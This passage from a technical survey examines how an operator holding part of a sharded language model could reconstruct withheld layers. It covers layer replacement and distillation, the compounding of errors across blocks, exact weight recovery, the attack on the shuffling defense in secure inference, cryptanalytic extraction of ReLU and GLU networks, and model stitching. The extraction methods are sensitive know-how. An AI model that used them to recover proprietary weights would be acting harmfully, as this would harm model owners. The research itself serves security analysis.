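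The replacement was either a feed-forward network with random starting weights or a full transformer layer that began as a copy of the first deleted layer. The table gives average scores on 12 multiple-choice tests, which the paper calls classification, and on three generation tests, in which the model writes its answer.

| Model | What fills the gap | Multiple choice | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
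| Llama 2 7B | Original layers | 49.2 | 32.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | Nothing | 44.0 | 19.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Feed-forward network | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Transformer layer | 45.2 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | Original layers | 57.0 | 36.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | Nothing | 54.5 | 22.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | Feed-forward network | 53.2 | 28.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | Transformer layer | 53.1 | 27.9 |

The repaired models kept about 93 per cent of their multiple-choice performance and 77 per cent of their generation performance. The multiple-choice figure is weak evidence that the replacements help, because the 13B model scored higher with the gap left empty than with either replacement network. The replacements did improve agreement with the original model's answers and performance on the generation tests.

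The generation average includes a steep drop in maths. With a transformer layer in the gap, the 7B model summarised articles about as well as the original, but its score on grade-school maths problems fell from 16.5 to 1.8 per cent. The 13B model's score fell from 29.0 to 4.7 per cent. The 77 per cent figure also depends on the choice of tests. *Train Overcomplete, Deploy Compact* (Oh, Lee and Ryu, 2026) retrained LLM-Streamline for the same two models and tested it on conversational questions, maths and trivia, where it kept 60 per cent of the 7B model's performance and 64 per cent of the 13B model's.

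Chen and colleagues removed the equivalent of nine of the 32 layers in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its multiple-choice average fell from 63.2 to 36.9 with nothing in the gap, and a trained transformer layer brought it back to 57.1, or 91 per cent of the original. Yun and colleagues' linear map kept 89 per cent with seven layers missing and 80 per cent with 11. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different tests, but a nonlinear replacement seems to work better than a linear one when the gap is large. With about half of Llama 2 7B removed, however, a transformer layer raised the average only from 34.6 to 38.5, against 49.2 for the original.

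### What to put in the gap

A feed-forward network and a transformer layer worked about equally well as replacements in LLM-Streamline's main tests. The feed-forward network scored slightly higher on multiple choice, and each did better on some of the generation tasks. But the feed-forward network had stopped improving by the tenth pass through the data, while the transformer layer's loss was still falling after the twentieth. The feed-forward network also had an easy task, because LLM-Streamline removes the layers that change the vectors' direction least, and the attention in the remaining layers still works. If an owner withheld layers that look up information elsewhere in the text, a replacement without attention would probably do much worse.

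Starting weights mattered even less. A transformer layer that started from random weights averaged 45.1 on the multiple-choice tests, compared with 45.2 for one that started as a copy of the first deleted layer and 45.6 for a copy of the last. This result is useful to an operator, who has no deleted layer to copy. However, a single layer from the gap approximates the whole gap poorly, so the copies may not have started much closer to a good replacement than the random weights did.

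Chen and colleagues also tried a final stage in which they trained the replacement inside the full model on next-token prediction, with everything else frozen. One pass over the 30,000 samples raised the multiple-choice average from 45.2 to 46.7. With all 5.49 million samples, the maths score reached 10.6 per cent, compared with 2.05 after the shorter run and 16.5 for the original model. The longer run took about 100 times as much computation. The replacement was a single transformer layer in both runs, so its size can't fully explain the earlier failure at maths.

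Oh and colleagues developed OverRep to train a small replacement better. It trains the two layers after the gap to do the missing layers' work as well as their own. During training, it replaces every weight matrix P in the first of these layers, and all or some of those in the second, with D(P + W). W starts at zero and D as the identity matrix, so the layers initially behave as they did before. The method also gradually introduces a nonlinear function between the two multiplications, then removes it. At the end, D(P + W) multiplies out to a single matrix of the same shape as P, so the finished layers are no larger than ordinary ones. The researchers call the enlarged layers an overcomplete recovery module because they have far more adjustable weights during training than afterwards.

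They recorded 120,000 samples of 1,024 tokens each, about 123 million tokens in total, and trained on them for 20 passes. For comparison, they trained LLM-Streamline on the same samples for 100 passes. The table shows how much of Llama 3.1 8B's original performance each method kept.

| Share of model removed | Method | Multiple choice | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | LLM-Streamline | 88.9% | 46.8% |
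| 25% | OverRep | 91.3% | 50.0% |
| 50% | LLM-Streamline | 64.9% | 5.7% |
| 50% | OverRep | 69.5% | 14.7% |

A test on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B compared training with and without the extra matrices. With a quarter of the model removed, replacement layers trained with the matrices kept 90.2 per cent of multiple-choice performance and 47.1 per cent of generation performance. The same layers trained without them kept 86.9 and 35.8 per cent. The finished layers have the same size and form in both cases, so part of the usual performance loss comes from training that stops at poor weights.

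Generation improved even more when Oh and colleagues trained OverRep to match the original model's output probabilities instead of the activations. Generation performance rose from 47.1 to 61.0 per cent with a quarter of the 3B model removed, and from 10.7 to 26.7 per cent with half removed. Multiple-choice performance rose by less than two points, and training time increased from 4.6 to 7.0 hours on a graphics card. An operator can therefore use recordings from the block's two boundaries to restore much of a model's ability to recognise a correct answer, but access to the final output helps more with restoring its ability to write one.

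In *Thinking at the Right Size*, Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) used LLM-Streamline to replace stretches of layers in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with one transformer layer taken from the original model. They trained on a billion tokens, using 80 per cent for matching activations and the rest for next-token prediction. The repaired models still performed poorly on tests of maths, instruction-following and general knowledge that required written answers, especially when many layers had been replaced.

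Their own method, ADAPT, did substantially better than LLM-Streamline at every model size with the same data and budget. It removes alternate layers but keeps the last, then trains the whole shortened model to predict text and to match the original's output probabilities and intermediate activations. In a separate test, matching only the direction of the activations worked about as well as using all three objectives, so activations can be a sufficient training target for generation. LLM-Streamline probably did worse because it replaces the whole gap with one layer, because it trains that layer mostly in isolation, or both.

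### How errors build up between blocks

An operator who can see the activations between the missing layers, as a Petals client can, can fit each layer separately. Each fit is a smaller problem with its own target, and the fits can run in parallel on different machines. Bercovich and colleagues found that training this way converges faster and allows larger steps than training a whole model, partly because each replacement receives the original model's activations rather than the output of a partly trained replacement before it.

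The drawback appears when the replacements run together. Take two layers, f₁ and f₂, with replacements g₁ and g₂ that miss their targets by e₁ and e₂ on the recordings. In the joined model, g₂ receives f₁(x) + e₁, which differs from the inputs it trained on. For small errors, the pair as a whole is wrong by

g₂(g₁(x)) − f₂(f₁(x)) ≈ J₂e₁ + e₂

where the matrix J₂ describes how g₂'s output responds to small changes in its input. If g₂ has a residual connection, J₂ is the identity matrix plus a correction. The first error therefore passes through and g₂ may enlarge it, while adding an error of its own.

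Suppose that each of seven replacements adds an error of length 1 and lengthens the errors it receives by 10 per cent. If all the errors point in the same direction, the final error has length 1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁶, or about 9.5. If they are all perpendicular, the length is about 3.6. Real errors may grow larger, because a large error can move the next layer's input far from its training data, where the formula no longer holds.

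Joint training corrects this by running the replacements as a chain. The operator feeds X_in to the first, passes each output to the next, compares the last output with X_out and updates all the replacements together. If g₁ always makes one coordinate 0.1 too large, training g₂ separately does not teach it to correct the error, but joint training can teach it to subtract the excess. Joint training requires recordings from only the two outer boundaries, but enough memory to train all the replacements at once. An operator who has the rest of the model can also compare the final output probabilities, which concentrates the training on errors that affect predictions.

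Puzzle shows how much joint training can add. Bercovich and colleagues at Nvidia started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which has 80 layers. They created versions of each layer's attention and feed-forward parts that need less computation, and trained these separately on a billion tokens using the original model's activations. A search program then picked a combination that would run fast on one graphics card. Finally, they trained the assembled model, Nemotron-51B, which has 51 billion weights, to match the original's intermediate activations and output probabilities. MT-Bench in the table below is a conversation test scored out of 10.

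| Model | Tokens for joint training | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained parts | None | 78.39 | 8.67 |
| After short joint training | 5 billion | 79.61 | 8.87 |
| After full joint training | 45 billion | 80.20 | 8.99 |
| Original | – | 81.66 | 8.93 |

The separately trained parts already worked well together, but Puzzle is an easy test of reconstruction because the new model kept much of the original. When Bercovich and colleagues limited the search to deleting parts, with no trained replacements, the model still scored 75.4 on MMLU. The replacements therefore added about three points to reach 78.39.

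Separate training needed relatively little data. Cutting the training data from a billion tokens to 250 million lowered MMLU only from 78.54 to 78.27. MT-Bench fell from 8.98 to 8.51, but some of that fall may be noise, because the main model, also trained on a billion tokens, scored 8.67. The choice of text mattered more than the amount. Training on old books from Project Gutenberg instead of a broad mixture lowered MMLU from 78.39 to 74.84, and the score on its science and maths questions from 70.35 to 64.5.

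The result of joint training also depends on the target. Training on five billion tokens with plain next-token prediction lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.67 to 7.71, perhaps because the text differed from the data that had made the original a good assistant. Training to match only the original's intermediate activations instead raised the score to 8.74, and matching only its output probabilities left it almost unchanged at 8.68. An operator who has recorded the original's activations therefore has better training data for this stage than someone who has only text.

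### Attention Editing

Cheng and colleagues replaced the attention in two Qwen3 models with designs that use less memory. They kept the output matrix of each attention block and all the feed-forward weights, but initialized most of the other attention weights randomly, and at first the models could not answer any questions. Training the whole model from this point to match the original's output probabilities stalled. Errors from the random early layers grew with depth, and the final output gave too poor a signal to correct them.

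They therefore trained each new attention part separately on 2 billion tokens, in sequences of about 8,000, with the original model's activations as input. Then they trained the whole model on another 6 billion tokens, mainly to match the original's output probabilities, with a weak penalty for differences in the direction of intermediate activations. The results for Qwen3-8B were close to the original's. In the table, C-Eval is a Chinese test of general knowledge. The model could reason before answering in both C-Eval and the maths test.

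| Attention in Qwen3-8B | MMLU | Grade-school maths | C-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.47 | 95.98 | 83.80 |
| Compressed keys and values | 71.77 | 95.00 | 79.20 |
| Mostly limited to the last 128 tokens | 73.26 | 94.31 | 78.90 |

The larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, showed the same pattern, losing one to two points in maths and about five on C-Eval. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model can make up for small defects when it reasons step by step through a maths problem, but not when it has to recall a fact.

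This experiment comes closest to rebuilding attention without the original weights, and its 8 billion tokens are a tiny fraction of the 36 trillion in Qwen3's pre-training. But the query, key and value matrices make up only about 13 per cent of the weights in a Qwen3-8B layer. An operator would also have to learn the rest, including the feed-forward parts, which many researchers believe store much of a model's knowledge. The experiment also used activations from inside each layer, where the output of attention has not yet been added to the residual stream. Someone at the boundaries of a layer sees only the combined effect of attention and the feed-forward part.

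### Starting weights and full-size replacements

Most of these experiments start from the original weights, which an operator doesn't have. Puzzle builds its smaller parts from the originals by removing the least useful channels or averaging attention heads, so training only has to correct the errors this introduces. Attention Editing keeps every feed-forward part. LLM-Streamline's randomly initialized layer did about as well as its copied layers, but it was a single layer trained to approximate a whole gap.

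OverRep's starting weights would be easier to obtain, because they come from layers just after the gap, which an operator running the next stage already has. That operator would also have access to the target, the activations after those layers. Copying neighbouring layers into the gap would be a natural starting point for any replacement, but none of these studies tests how well it works when the replacement has as many layers as the original.

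The operator benefits from being free to use a full-size replacement, because a small one may be unable to reach zero error however long it trains. If g has the same architecture as the withheld block, the original weights would give it zero error on exact recordings.

Training may not find such a solution. In the OverRep test, even two layers with well-chosen starting weights settled on a worse result than they are capable of. A larger replacement also needs more data to avoid fitting peculiarities of the recordings. Still, ADAPT succeeded with half of the original layers, while LLM-Streamline struggled with one in place of the whole gap, which suggests that extra layers help. A well-supplied operator could therefore probably do better on the same gap than LLM-Streamline did. None of these experiments replaces several complete layers with the same number of randomly initialised ones, which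 would be the most direct test.

### When only one side is visible

All of these methods need both X_in and X_out. An operator who sees only X_out, and can neither compute nor recover X_in, has to estimate the input and the weights together. *UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) demonstrated an early version of this attack on split learning, in which a client keeps its private data and the first layers of a network, and a server runs the rest. The server's operator knows the design of the client's layers but not their weights or the data, and sees only the activations the client sends.

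The attack starts with an invented input x̃ and random weights w, and tries to minimise

‖g(x̃; w) − X_out‖²

The attack alternates between adjusting x̃ for some steps with w fixed and adjusting w with x̃ fixed. A penalty on sharp differences between neighbouring pixels pushes x̃ towards natural-looking images. On small image classifiers, the attack recovered recognisable images and a working copy of the client's layers when the client held only a few layers. The results got worse as the client held more.

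The main difficulty is that many combinations of inputs and weights explain the same output. If the first step multiplies the input x by a matrix W, then for any invertible matrix A,

Wx = (WA⁻¹)(Ax)

so the weights WA⁻¹ with the input Ax fit exactly as well as the true ones. For images, the smoothness penalty rules out many of the false answers. The vectors in the middle of a language model have no comparable visual structure, and a withheld block may contain far more weights than UnSplit's small networks. If the withheld block is the first in a language model, the operator has a better option, because learning the text turns the problem back into ordinary training on pairs.

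An operator who sees only X_in has no output activations from the block to use as a training target. If it has the weights of all the later layers, it can train the replacement through them to match the original model's final output. Attention Editing's failed first attempt shows that such training can stall when random weights are spread through the whole model, although a single gap between intact layers may be easier to fill. If the later layers are missing too, the replacement has to map X_in all the way to the model's output.

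## When the original weights can be recovered exactly

A copy with the withheld block's original weights would also work on inputs unlike any in the recordings, but a low error on the recordings does not show that training has found those weights. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, prove that for any finite set of test inputs between 0 and 1, there are two different ReLU networks with three hidden units each that agree on every test input. Each network outputs zero except for a narrow spike that fits between the test inputs. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) measures output agreement and weight recovery separately.

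### Different weights, same function

Reordering and rescaling units, described earlier, are not the only changes to the weights that leave a network's function the same. Such changes are called symmetries, and some depend on the nonlinear function. With tanh, for which tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), someone can reverse the sign of every weight into and out of a unit. GELU and SiLU, the smooth functions that BLOOM and Llama use, have a less obvious property. Writing σ for either of them,

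σ(z) − σ(−z) = z

Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024) point out in *Expand-and-Cluster* that two units with opposite weights can cancel each other's nonlinear parts and together compute a linear function. A network with spare units can compute the same linear function with many different sets of weights.

Attention has a larger family of symmetries. A head uses its query matrix W_Q and key matrix W_K only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, which turns a pair of token vectors into a score. For any invertible matrix U,

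(W_Q U)(W_K (U⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q U U⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

so the new matrices give exactly the same scores. The value matrix and the head's part of the output matrix can change together in the same way. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, explain that for almost all weights, these changes and the reordering of heads are the only ones that leave plain attention unchanged.

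Llama models also use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The rotation comes between W_Q and W_K, so U cancels only if it commutes with every rotation. Tran and colleagues show that U can then only rotate and rescale separate pairs of coordinates. For a head with 128 coordinates, this reduces the number of free parameters in U from 16,384 to 128. The restriction doesn't apply to the value and output matrices.

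Finding any of these equivalent sets of weights counts as "exact" recovery, so the ambiguity does not protect the owner. The ambiguity also affects only a small part of the model. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) estimates that in some plain multi-head attention networks, the function the network computes determines about 90 per cent of the parameters.

### A linear layer with both sides visible

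Exact recovery is easiest for a single linear layer, which multiplies its input by a d × d matrix W. Record d inputs, none of which is a combination of the others, and stack them as the rows of a square matrix X. With the outputs stacked as Y,

Y = XW, so W = X⁻¹Y

Take d = 2 and suppose the layer turns (1, 0) into (0.5, 2) and (1, 1) into (1.5, 1). The first output is the first row of W, and subtracting it from the second output gives the second row, (1, −1). A third pair can test whether the layer is linear. If it is, (2, 3) becomes (4, 1), and any other output would mean that the layer does more than multiply by W.

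This is the least-squares problem from the linear-map experiments, except that the error can reach zero. A layer with a bias (a constant vector added to the output) needs one more pair.

The same method works for a deep network if the values between its layers are visible and the nonlinear function is reversible. With tanh, for example, an operator can undo the tanh on each layer's output and solve a linear system for that layer's weights. Sarangi and colleagues prove that, for almost all weights and inputs, one more input than the width of the widest layer is enough. A network with ten layers of width 1,000 would need 1,001 inputs. If only the final output is visible, their general guarantee for the same network requires about 20 million inputs, twice the number of weights plus one. The layer-by-layer method doesn't work with ReLU, because it turns every negative number into zero, or with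 GELU and SiLU, because they give some pairs of numbers the same output.

### Shuffled activations in secure inference

Some systems for private computation expose the inputs and outputs of every linear layer. Secure inference aims to let a client run a server's model without revealing the client's text or the server's weights. Cryptographic methods handle matrix multiplication fairly efficiently but are slow on nonlinear steps, which take 75 to 90 per cent of the total time. Faster designs send the intermediate activations to the client, which computes the nonlinear steps without encryption. To protect the weights, the server first shuffles the entries of each vector into a new random order. The designers considered this safe because a vector with only 100 entries has about 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders.

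*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) showed that shuffling does not prevent weight recovery. The attack recovered the weights of two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2, up to the order of rows and columns, which does not affect what the model computes. The number of queries grows in proportion to the largest layer width. Extra depth requires no more queries, because each query returns a vector from every layer. The attack took 32,768 queries for Pythia-70m and about 49,000 for GPT-2, and would cost under a dollar for each model at commercial prices. In most cases, the recovered weights differed from the originals by 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² in the L1 norm, which is based on absolute differences.

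The recorded activation vectors were so similar to each other that poor conditioning was the main source of error. Li and colleagues therefore collected 16 times as many vectors as the algebra requires. They also discarded singular values smaller than a ten-millionth of the largest. Keeping more of the small singular values improved the recovered weights up to a point, after which numerical noise made them worse.

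When the recovered layers ran together, these small errors raised perplexity from 31.81 to 44.46 for Pythia-70m and from 21.11 to 47.92 for GPT-2. At most six minutes of further training lowered it to 32.43 and 21.15, respectively. GPT-2 would then pass the half-point test of equivalence that Long and colleagues suggested, while Pythia-70m would narrowly miss it. Both models are tiny by current standards, and Li and colleagues expect recovered weights to become less accurate as models grow.

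### Why a pipeline boundary is harder

An operator in a sharded model sees much less than the client in secure inference. Even a single withheld Llama layer contains seven large weight matrices, four in attention and three in the feed-forward part. The layer normalises its vectors twice, computes attention weights with an exponential function, and applies SiLU. The operator sees none of the intermediate results.

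A small example shows the difference. Suppose a block computes y = b × tanh(a × x), where a and b are unknown. If the value after tanh is visible, one pair is enough: the operator can reverse tanh to find a, then divide y by the visible value to find b. With only x and y, one pair fits infinitely many choices of a and b. Two pairs are enough, but the equations are no longer linear. If x = 1 gives y = 1 and x = 2 gives y = 1.6, the ratio of the outputs is

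tanh(2a) / tanh(a) = 2 / (1 + tanh²(a)) = 1.6

so tanh(a) is 0.5 or −0.5. The solutions are a ≈ 0.549 with b = 2, and the same numbers with both signs reversed.

This works because an identity happens to link tanh(2a) to tanh(a). No comparable formula is known for a transformer layer. For seven layers of Llama 3.1 8B, around 370,000 recorded tokens would provide as many equations as unknown weights, but the equations are difficult to solve because each one mixes weights from all seven layers through several nonlinear steps. *Extraction meets Distillation* notes that numerical outputs add constraints but do not turn exact recovery of a deep network into ordinary linear regression.

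### Learning attention from examples and queries

Some methods provably recover or imitate attention in simplified settings. Chen and Li (2024), in *Provably learning a multi-head attention layer*, studied a learner that receives random examples rather than choosing them, and sees the complete output for each. Each input is a sequence of k tokens with d entries each, and every entry is 1 or −1 with equal probability. If the weights satisfy several conditions that rule out degenerate cases, the method finds a close imitation of a layer with m heads. However, the number of examples grows like kd raised to a power proportional to m, and the running time grows like kd raised to a power proportional to m³.

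Chen and Li also give evidence that exponential dependence on the number of heads is unavoidable in the worst case, even for sequences of two tokens. Part of this evidence depends on an unproved assumption from cryptography. The hard cases also violate the conditions their method requires, so layers that meet those conditions may be easier to learn.

The problem becomes much easier when the learner can choose the inputs. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) consider one attention head that returns a single number for the last token. A matrix W combines the query and key matrices, and a vector v combines the value matrix with the output weights. The learner first submits sequences of one token. That token gets all the attention, so W has no effect and d queries reveal the d entries of v. The learner then submits sequences of two tokens. The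 share of attention on the first token is a sigmoid function, which the learner can invert, so each query gives one linear equation for W.

With d = 1, every token is a number. Suppose the token 1 on its own gives an output of 2, so v = 2. The learner then submits the token 2 followed by the token 1, and the output is 3.5. The output would be 4 if all the attention were on the first token and 2 if it were all on the second, so the first token received three-quarters of the attention. The two scores are 2W and W, and they must differ by ln 3 to give that share, so W = ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

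Reversing the sigmoid is unreliable when one token gets almost all the attention, because a tiny rounding error can then change the recovered weight considerably. A share of 0.999 implies a difference in scores of 6.9, while 0.9999 implies 9.2. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that the method tolerates small errors if the weights are not too large and the vector v is far enough from zero. They also show that far fewer queries are enough when W has low rank, as it does in real attention heads, where queries and keys are much shorter than the token vectors.

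With several heads, the learner observes only the sum of their outputs. If two heads have the same W, they always attend to the same tokens, so only the sum of their v vectors can be recovered. In *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, Kim and Kim (2026) therefore merge such heads and recover the rest separately. Their method submits one token followed by different numbers of copies of another. Each head's output changes differently with the number of copies, so the learner can separate the heads' contributions. Further queries show which contributions belong to the same head.

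The method works if every number is exact. With outputs accurate to 180 digits, Kim and Kim recovered every head in every test, including layers with eight heads and 128-entry tokens. They then rounded the outputs to standard 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 digits. With three-entry tokens, recovery succeeded in 99 of 100 trials for two heads, one of 100 for four heads and none for eight. The compressed activations that Petals sends are far less precise than 64-bit numbers.

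Kim and Kim also extended the method to a one-layer transformer in which attention feeds into a ReLU feed-forward part without biases. The learner submits every sequence twice, the second time with all signs reversed, and subtracts one output from the other. This removes the effect of ReLU, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, but doubles the number of queries needed to find the heads. Under additional conditions on the feed-forward weights, a further stage reconstructs a feed-forward part that computes the same function as the original. Kim and Kim prove that this stage ends after a finite number of queries but give no formula for that number. The model has no residual connections or normalisation.

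These query methods all use a single output number, but an operator at a boundary sees a whole vector for each token. Sarangi and colleagues show how much full outputs can help. They consider a stack of attention layers with no feed-forward parts or normalisation, and assume the learner sees the complete output of every layer. The table compares the results for tokens with d = 4,096 entries.

| Result | Heads in the example | Formula for the number of inputs | Inputs needed |
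|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Li, random examples | 32 | (kd) to a power proportional to the number of heads | Over 10²²¹ for 2,048 tokens, if the power equals the number of heads |
| Bhattamishra and colleagues, chosen inputs | 1 | d² + d | 16.8 million |
| Kim and Kim, chosen inputs | 32 | 4Hd² − 2H + 1, for H heads | 2.1 billion |
| Sarangi and colleagues, chosen inputs and all layer outputs | 32 per layer | d(2H + 1) + 1 | 266,241 |

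### Recorded traffic and chosen inputs

The query methods let the learner submit any list of numbers as a token. Neither an operator who only records traffic nor a user who types text can do this, because the earlier layers determine the vectors inside the model. Among the methods for learning attention, only Chen and Li's works from examples the learner didn't choose. It assumes that the examples' entries are random and independent, but real activations cluster around a few directions.

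Recorded traffic can also leave parts of the block untested. If a ReLU unit stays at zero for every recorded token, its incoming weights could take many values without affecting any recorded output. This may not matter to an operator who only wants a useful model, because the unit would probably stay at zero for most future users too.

A Petals client is much closer to the setting of the query theorems, since it can send a server arbitrary vectors and ask it to run a single layer. In the theorems' simplified models, the score for the sum of two vectors is the sum of their scores, and Kim and Kim's method relies on this to match heads across queries. But a real layer applies RMSNorm to each vector before attention, which makes a doubled vector practically identical to the original. The scores therefore no longer add up, and the proof doesn't carry over. The client also receives only the combined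 output of attention and the feed-forward part.

### Expand-and-Cluster

One way to recover weights from ordinary input-output pairs is to start by training a replacement larger than the original. Training one of the same size often ends at a poor solution, even though a perfect one exists. Martinelli and colleagues trained 20 networks with four hidden units to imitate another network of the same size, and none matched it. Networks with two to eight times as many units did much better.

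Their method, Expand-and-Cluster, trains several of these oversized networks from different random starting weights. To imitate the original perfectly, each one must contain at least one copy of every original unit, possibly with its sign reversed or its scale changed. The spare units cancel out or duplicate others, and their weights differ between networks. The method therefore looks for units that recur across the networks, merges each set of matching units into one, and discards the rest. It then trains the smaller network a little further to remove the remaining error.

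Using networks four times as wide as the originals, the method correctly recovered 118 of 150 artificial networks that the researchers designed to be difficult. It also worked on image classifiers with one hidden layer of 64 to 256 units. In most cases the recovered layer was no more than 20 per cent too large, but for one ReLU network it was almost twice the correct size. The training images didn't have to match the original's. In one test, photographs of clothing were enough to recover a network trained on handwritten digits.

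The deepest trained image classifier that Martinelli and colleagues recovered had three hidden layers of 30 units each, and their reconstruction had four extra units in the last hidden layer. Larger networks need too much computation to reach the very low errors the method depends on. The method also doesn't yet handle residual connections, whose symmetries the researchers leave for future work. But the experiments suggest that an operator training a full-size replacement might get better results by making it wider than the missing block.

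### Extracting ReLU networks

Cryptographers have recovered deeper networks by choosing inputs that expose the behaviour of individual ReLU units. ReLU is made of two straight lines, so the slope of a ReLU network's output changes abruptly wherever a unit switches on or off. For example, the output of f(x) = 3 × ReLU(2x − 1) is flat up to x = 0.5 and then rises with a slope of 6. The position of the bend gives the ratio of the unit's bias to its weight, and the change in slope gives the product of its incoming and outgoing weights, here 2 × 3. When the network has many inputs, measurements around such bends give the direction of a unit's weights but not the side of the bend on which it is active, which is found in a separate step called sign recovery.

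Early methods took exponential time to recover the signs. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reduced this to polynomial time and demonstrated sign recovery on an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units. Weight directions remained difficult to find beyond about three layers, until improved methods found them in at least eight layers of networks trained to recognise small images.

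Extraction can work even when the network returns only a label, such as "dog" or "cat". In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) carried out the whole extraction on trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units. They recovered every unit except those that were always or almost always off. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98 per cent of 100,000 random inputs.

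An operator at a pipeline boundary sees the full output vector, which contains far more information than a label. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) shows that this vector reveals information about a unit's outgoing weights as well as its incoming ones. Using the full vector improved the paper's numerical estimates at 64-bit, 32-bit and even 16-bit precision.

These results are far from showing that a language model's weights can be recovered. The eight-layer classifier has about 1.2 million weights, while a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B has over 200 million. The label-only attack also assumes that the attacker can submit any input and knows the architecture, and that the network is an ordinary stack of fully connected layers. Some experiments use more information than this. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, several stages use gradients, hidden activations or the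 true weights of earlier layers, so the paper describes the results as assisted extraction.

Another obstacle is that BLOOM and Llama use GELU and SiLU instead of ReLU. These functions are smooth, so there are no abrupt bends to find. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) instead recovers the directions of the weights from the curvature of the output, then holds them fixed while fitting the rest of the copy. Llama's feed-forward part also multiplies the result of SiLU by a second linear function of the input. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) handles this design by adding the outputs for an input and its negative, which cancels the nonlinear part of SiLU and leaves only products of linear functions. The attacker must have access to the feed-forward part by itself, which the boundary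 of a whole layer doesn't provide.

### What remains unproved for real transformer layers

One general theorem does apply to complete transformers. Sarangi and colleagues prove that if a network has q weights and uses only analytic functions, its outputs on almost any 2q + 1 inputs determine the function it computes. Any other choice of weights that gave exactly the same outputs on all of those inputs would compute the same function everywhere. Analytic functions are very smooth, and they include softmax and SiLU but not ReLU. For seven layers of Llama 3.1 8B, 2q + 1 is about three billion inputs.

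The theorem doesn't provide a way to find such weights. It also assumes exact outputs, and "almost any" excludes some special sets of inputs. Activations from real text can take only certain values, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that recorded traffic would be good enough, however much the operator collects.

It is also unknown how far a real transformer's function determines its weights. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) list the settled cases in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*. For ordinary feed-forward networks with tanh, the function determines the weights up to known symmetries, apart from degenerate cases. Only partial results exist for deep ReLU networks, and the question is open for deep networks with softmax attention, even those without feed-forward parts.

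Residual connections make it harder to tell when the original weights can be recovered exactly. If one layer of a block adds nothing to the residual stream, moving that layer to another position changes the block's weights but not its function. Shahverdi and colleagues leave residual connections out of their theory for this kind of reason. An operator wouldn't need to know which equivalent version was the original, but it is hard to prove that a recovery method works without a full list of the symmetries.

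No theorem rules out exact recovery from boundary activations. The hardness results by Chen and Li concern worst-case weights and random inputs, so they don't show that a trained model's weights are hard to find, especially for someone who can choose the inputs.

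## Joining layers from another model with a stitching layer

Instead of training a replacement from random weights, an operator can borrow layers from another trained model, called the donor. The borrowed layers stay frozen, and the only new parts are small maps at the joins. These maps, called stitching layers, convert one model's activations into the form that the other model's layers expect. With a donor, the replacement for a withheld block is

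g(X_in) = S₂(D(S₁(X_in)))

where D is a run of the donor's layers, S₁ is the map into them and S₂ is the map back out. If both models have d = 4,096 and the maps are plain matrices, S₁ and S₂ have about 34 million weights between them, roughly 2 per cent as many as seven layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

Most stitching experiments have only one join, with the early layers of one network feeding the late layers of another. Researchers usually ran them to test whether two networks represent information in similar ways, but the results also show how well borrowed layers work.

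### A single join

Call the first network A and the second B. Write A≤ᵢ for the first i layers of A and B>ⱼ for all the layers of B after layer j. For an input x, the stitched network computes

B>ⱼ(S(A≤ᵢ(x)))

and training changes only S. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as

penalty = (lowest loss that any allowed S achieves) − (loss of B alone)

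If B misclassifies 7 per cent of images by itself and the best stitched network misclassifies 9 per cent, the penalty is two percentage points. The penalty can be negative, which means that B makes fewer errors with A's early layers than with its own. Researchers cannot search every possible S, so they train one and measure the penalty on new data.

Two networks can need a stitching layer between them even when they compute the same function. Suppose B is a copy of A with two hidden units swapped. When A's activations are (3, 1), B's are (1, 3), so passing A's activations directly to B's later layers produces the wrong output. A matrix that swaps the two entries fixes this completely.

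The usual stitching layer for transformers is an affine map, h → hP + b, which applies the same matrix P and constant vector b to every token. Image networks often store their activations as a grid, with a list of numbers called channels at each position. Their usual stitching layer is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same matrix to the channels at every position. Neither map can move information between tokens or positions.

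Researchers keep the map simple because a powerful one could itself compute what the missing layers did. To check for this, Bansal and colleagues stitched the early layers of a network with random weights to a trained one. The penalty was high, especially when many of the layers were random, so the map could not make up for untrained layers.

### Direct matching and task-loss matching

There are two standard ways to fit S. Direct matching makes the converted activations as close as possible to the ones B would have produced itself, by minimising

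‖S(A≤ᵢ(x)) − B≤ⱼ(x)‖²

For an affine map, this is ordinary least squares and doesn't require running any later layers. Task-loss matching runs the whole stitched network, measures the error of the final output, and backpropagates it through B's frozen layers to adjust S. It does not use B's own activations.

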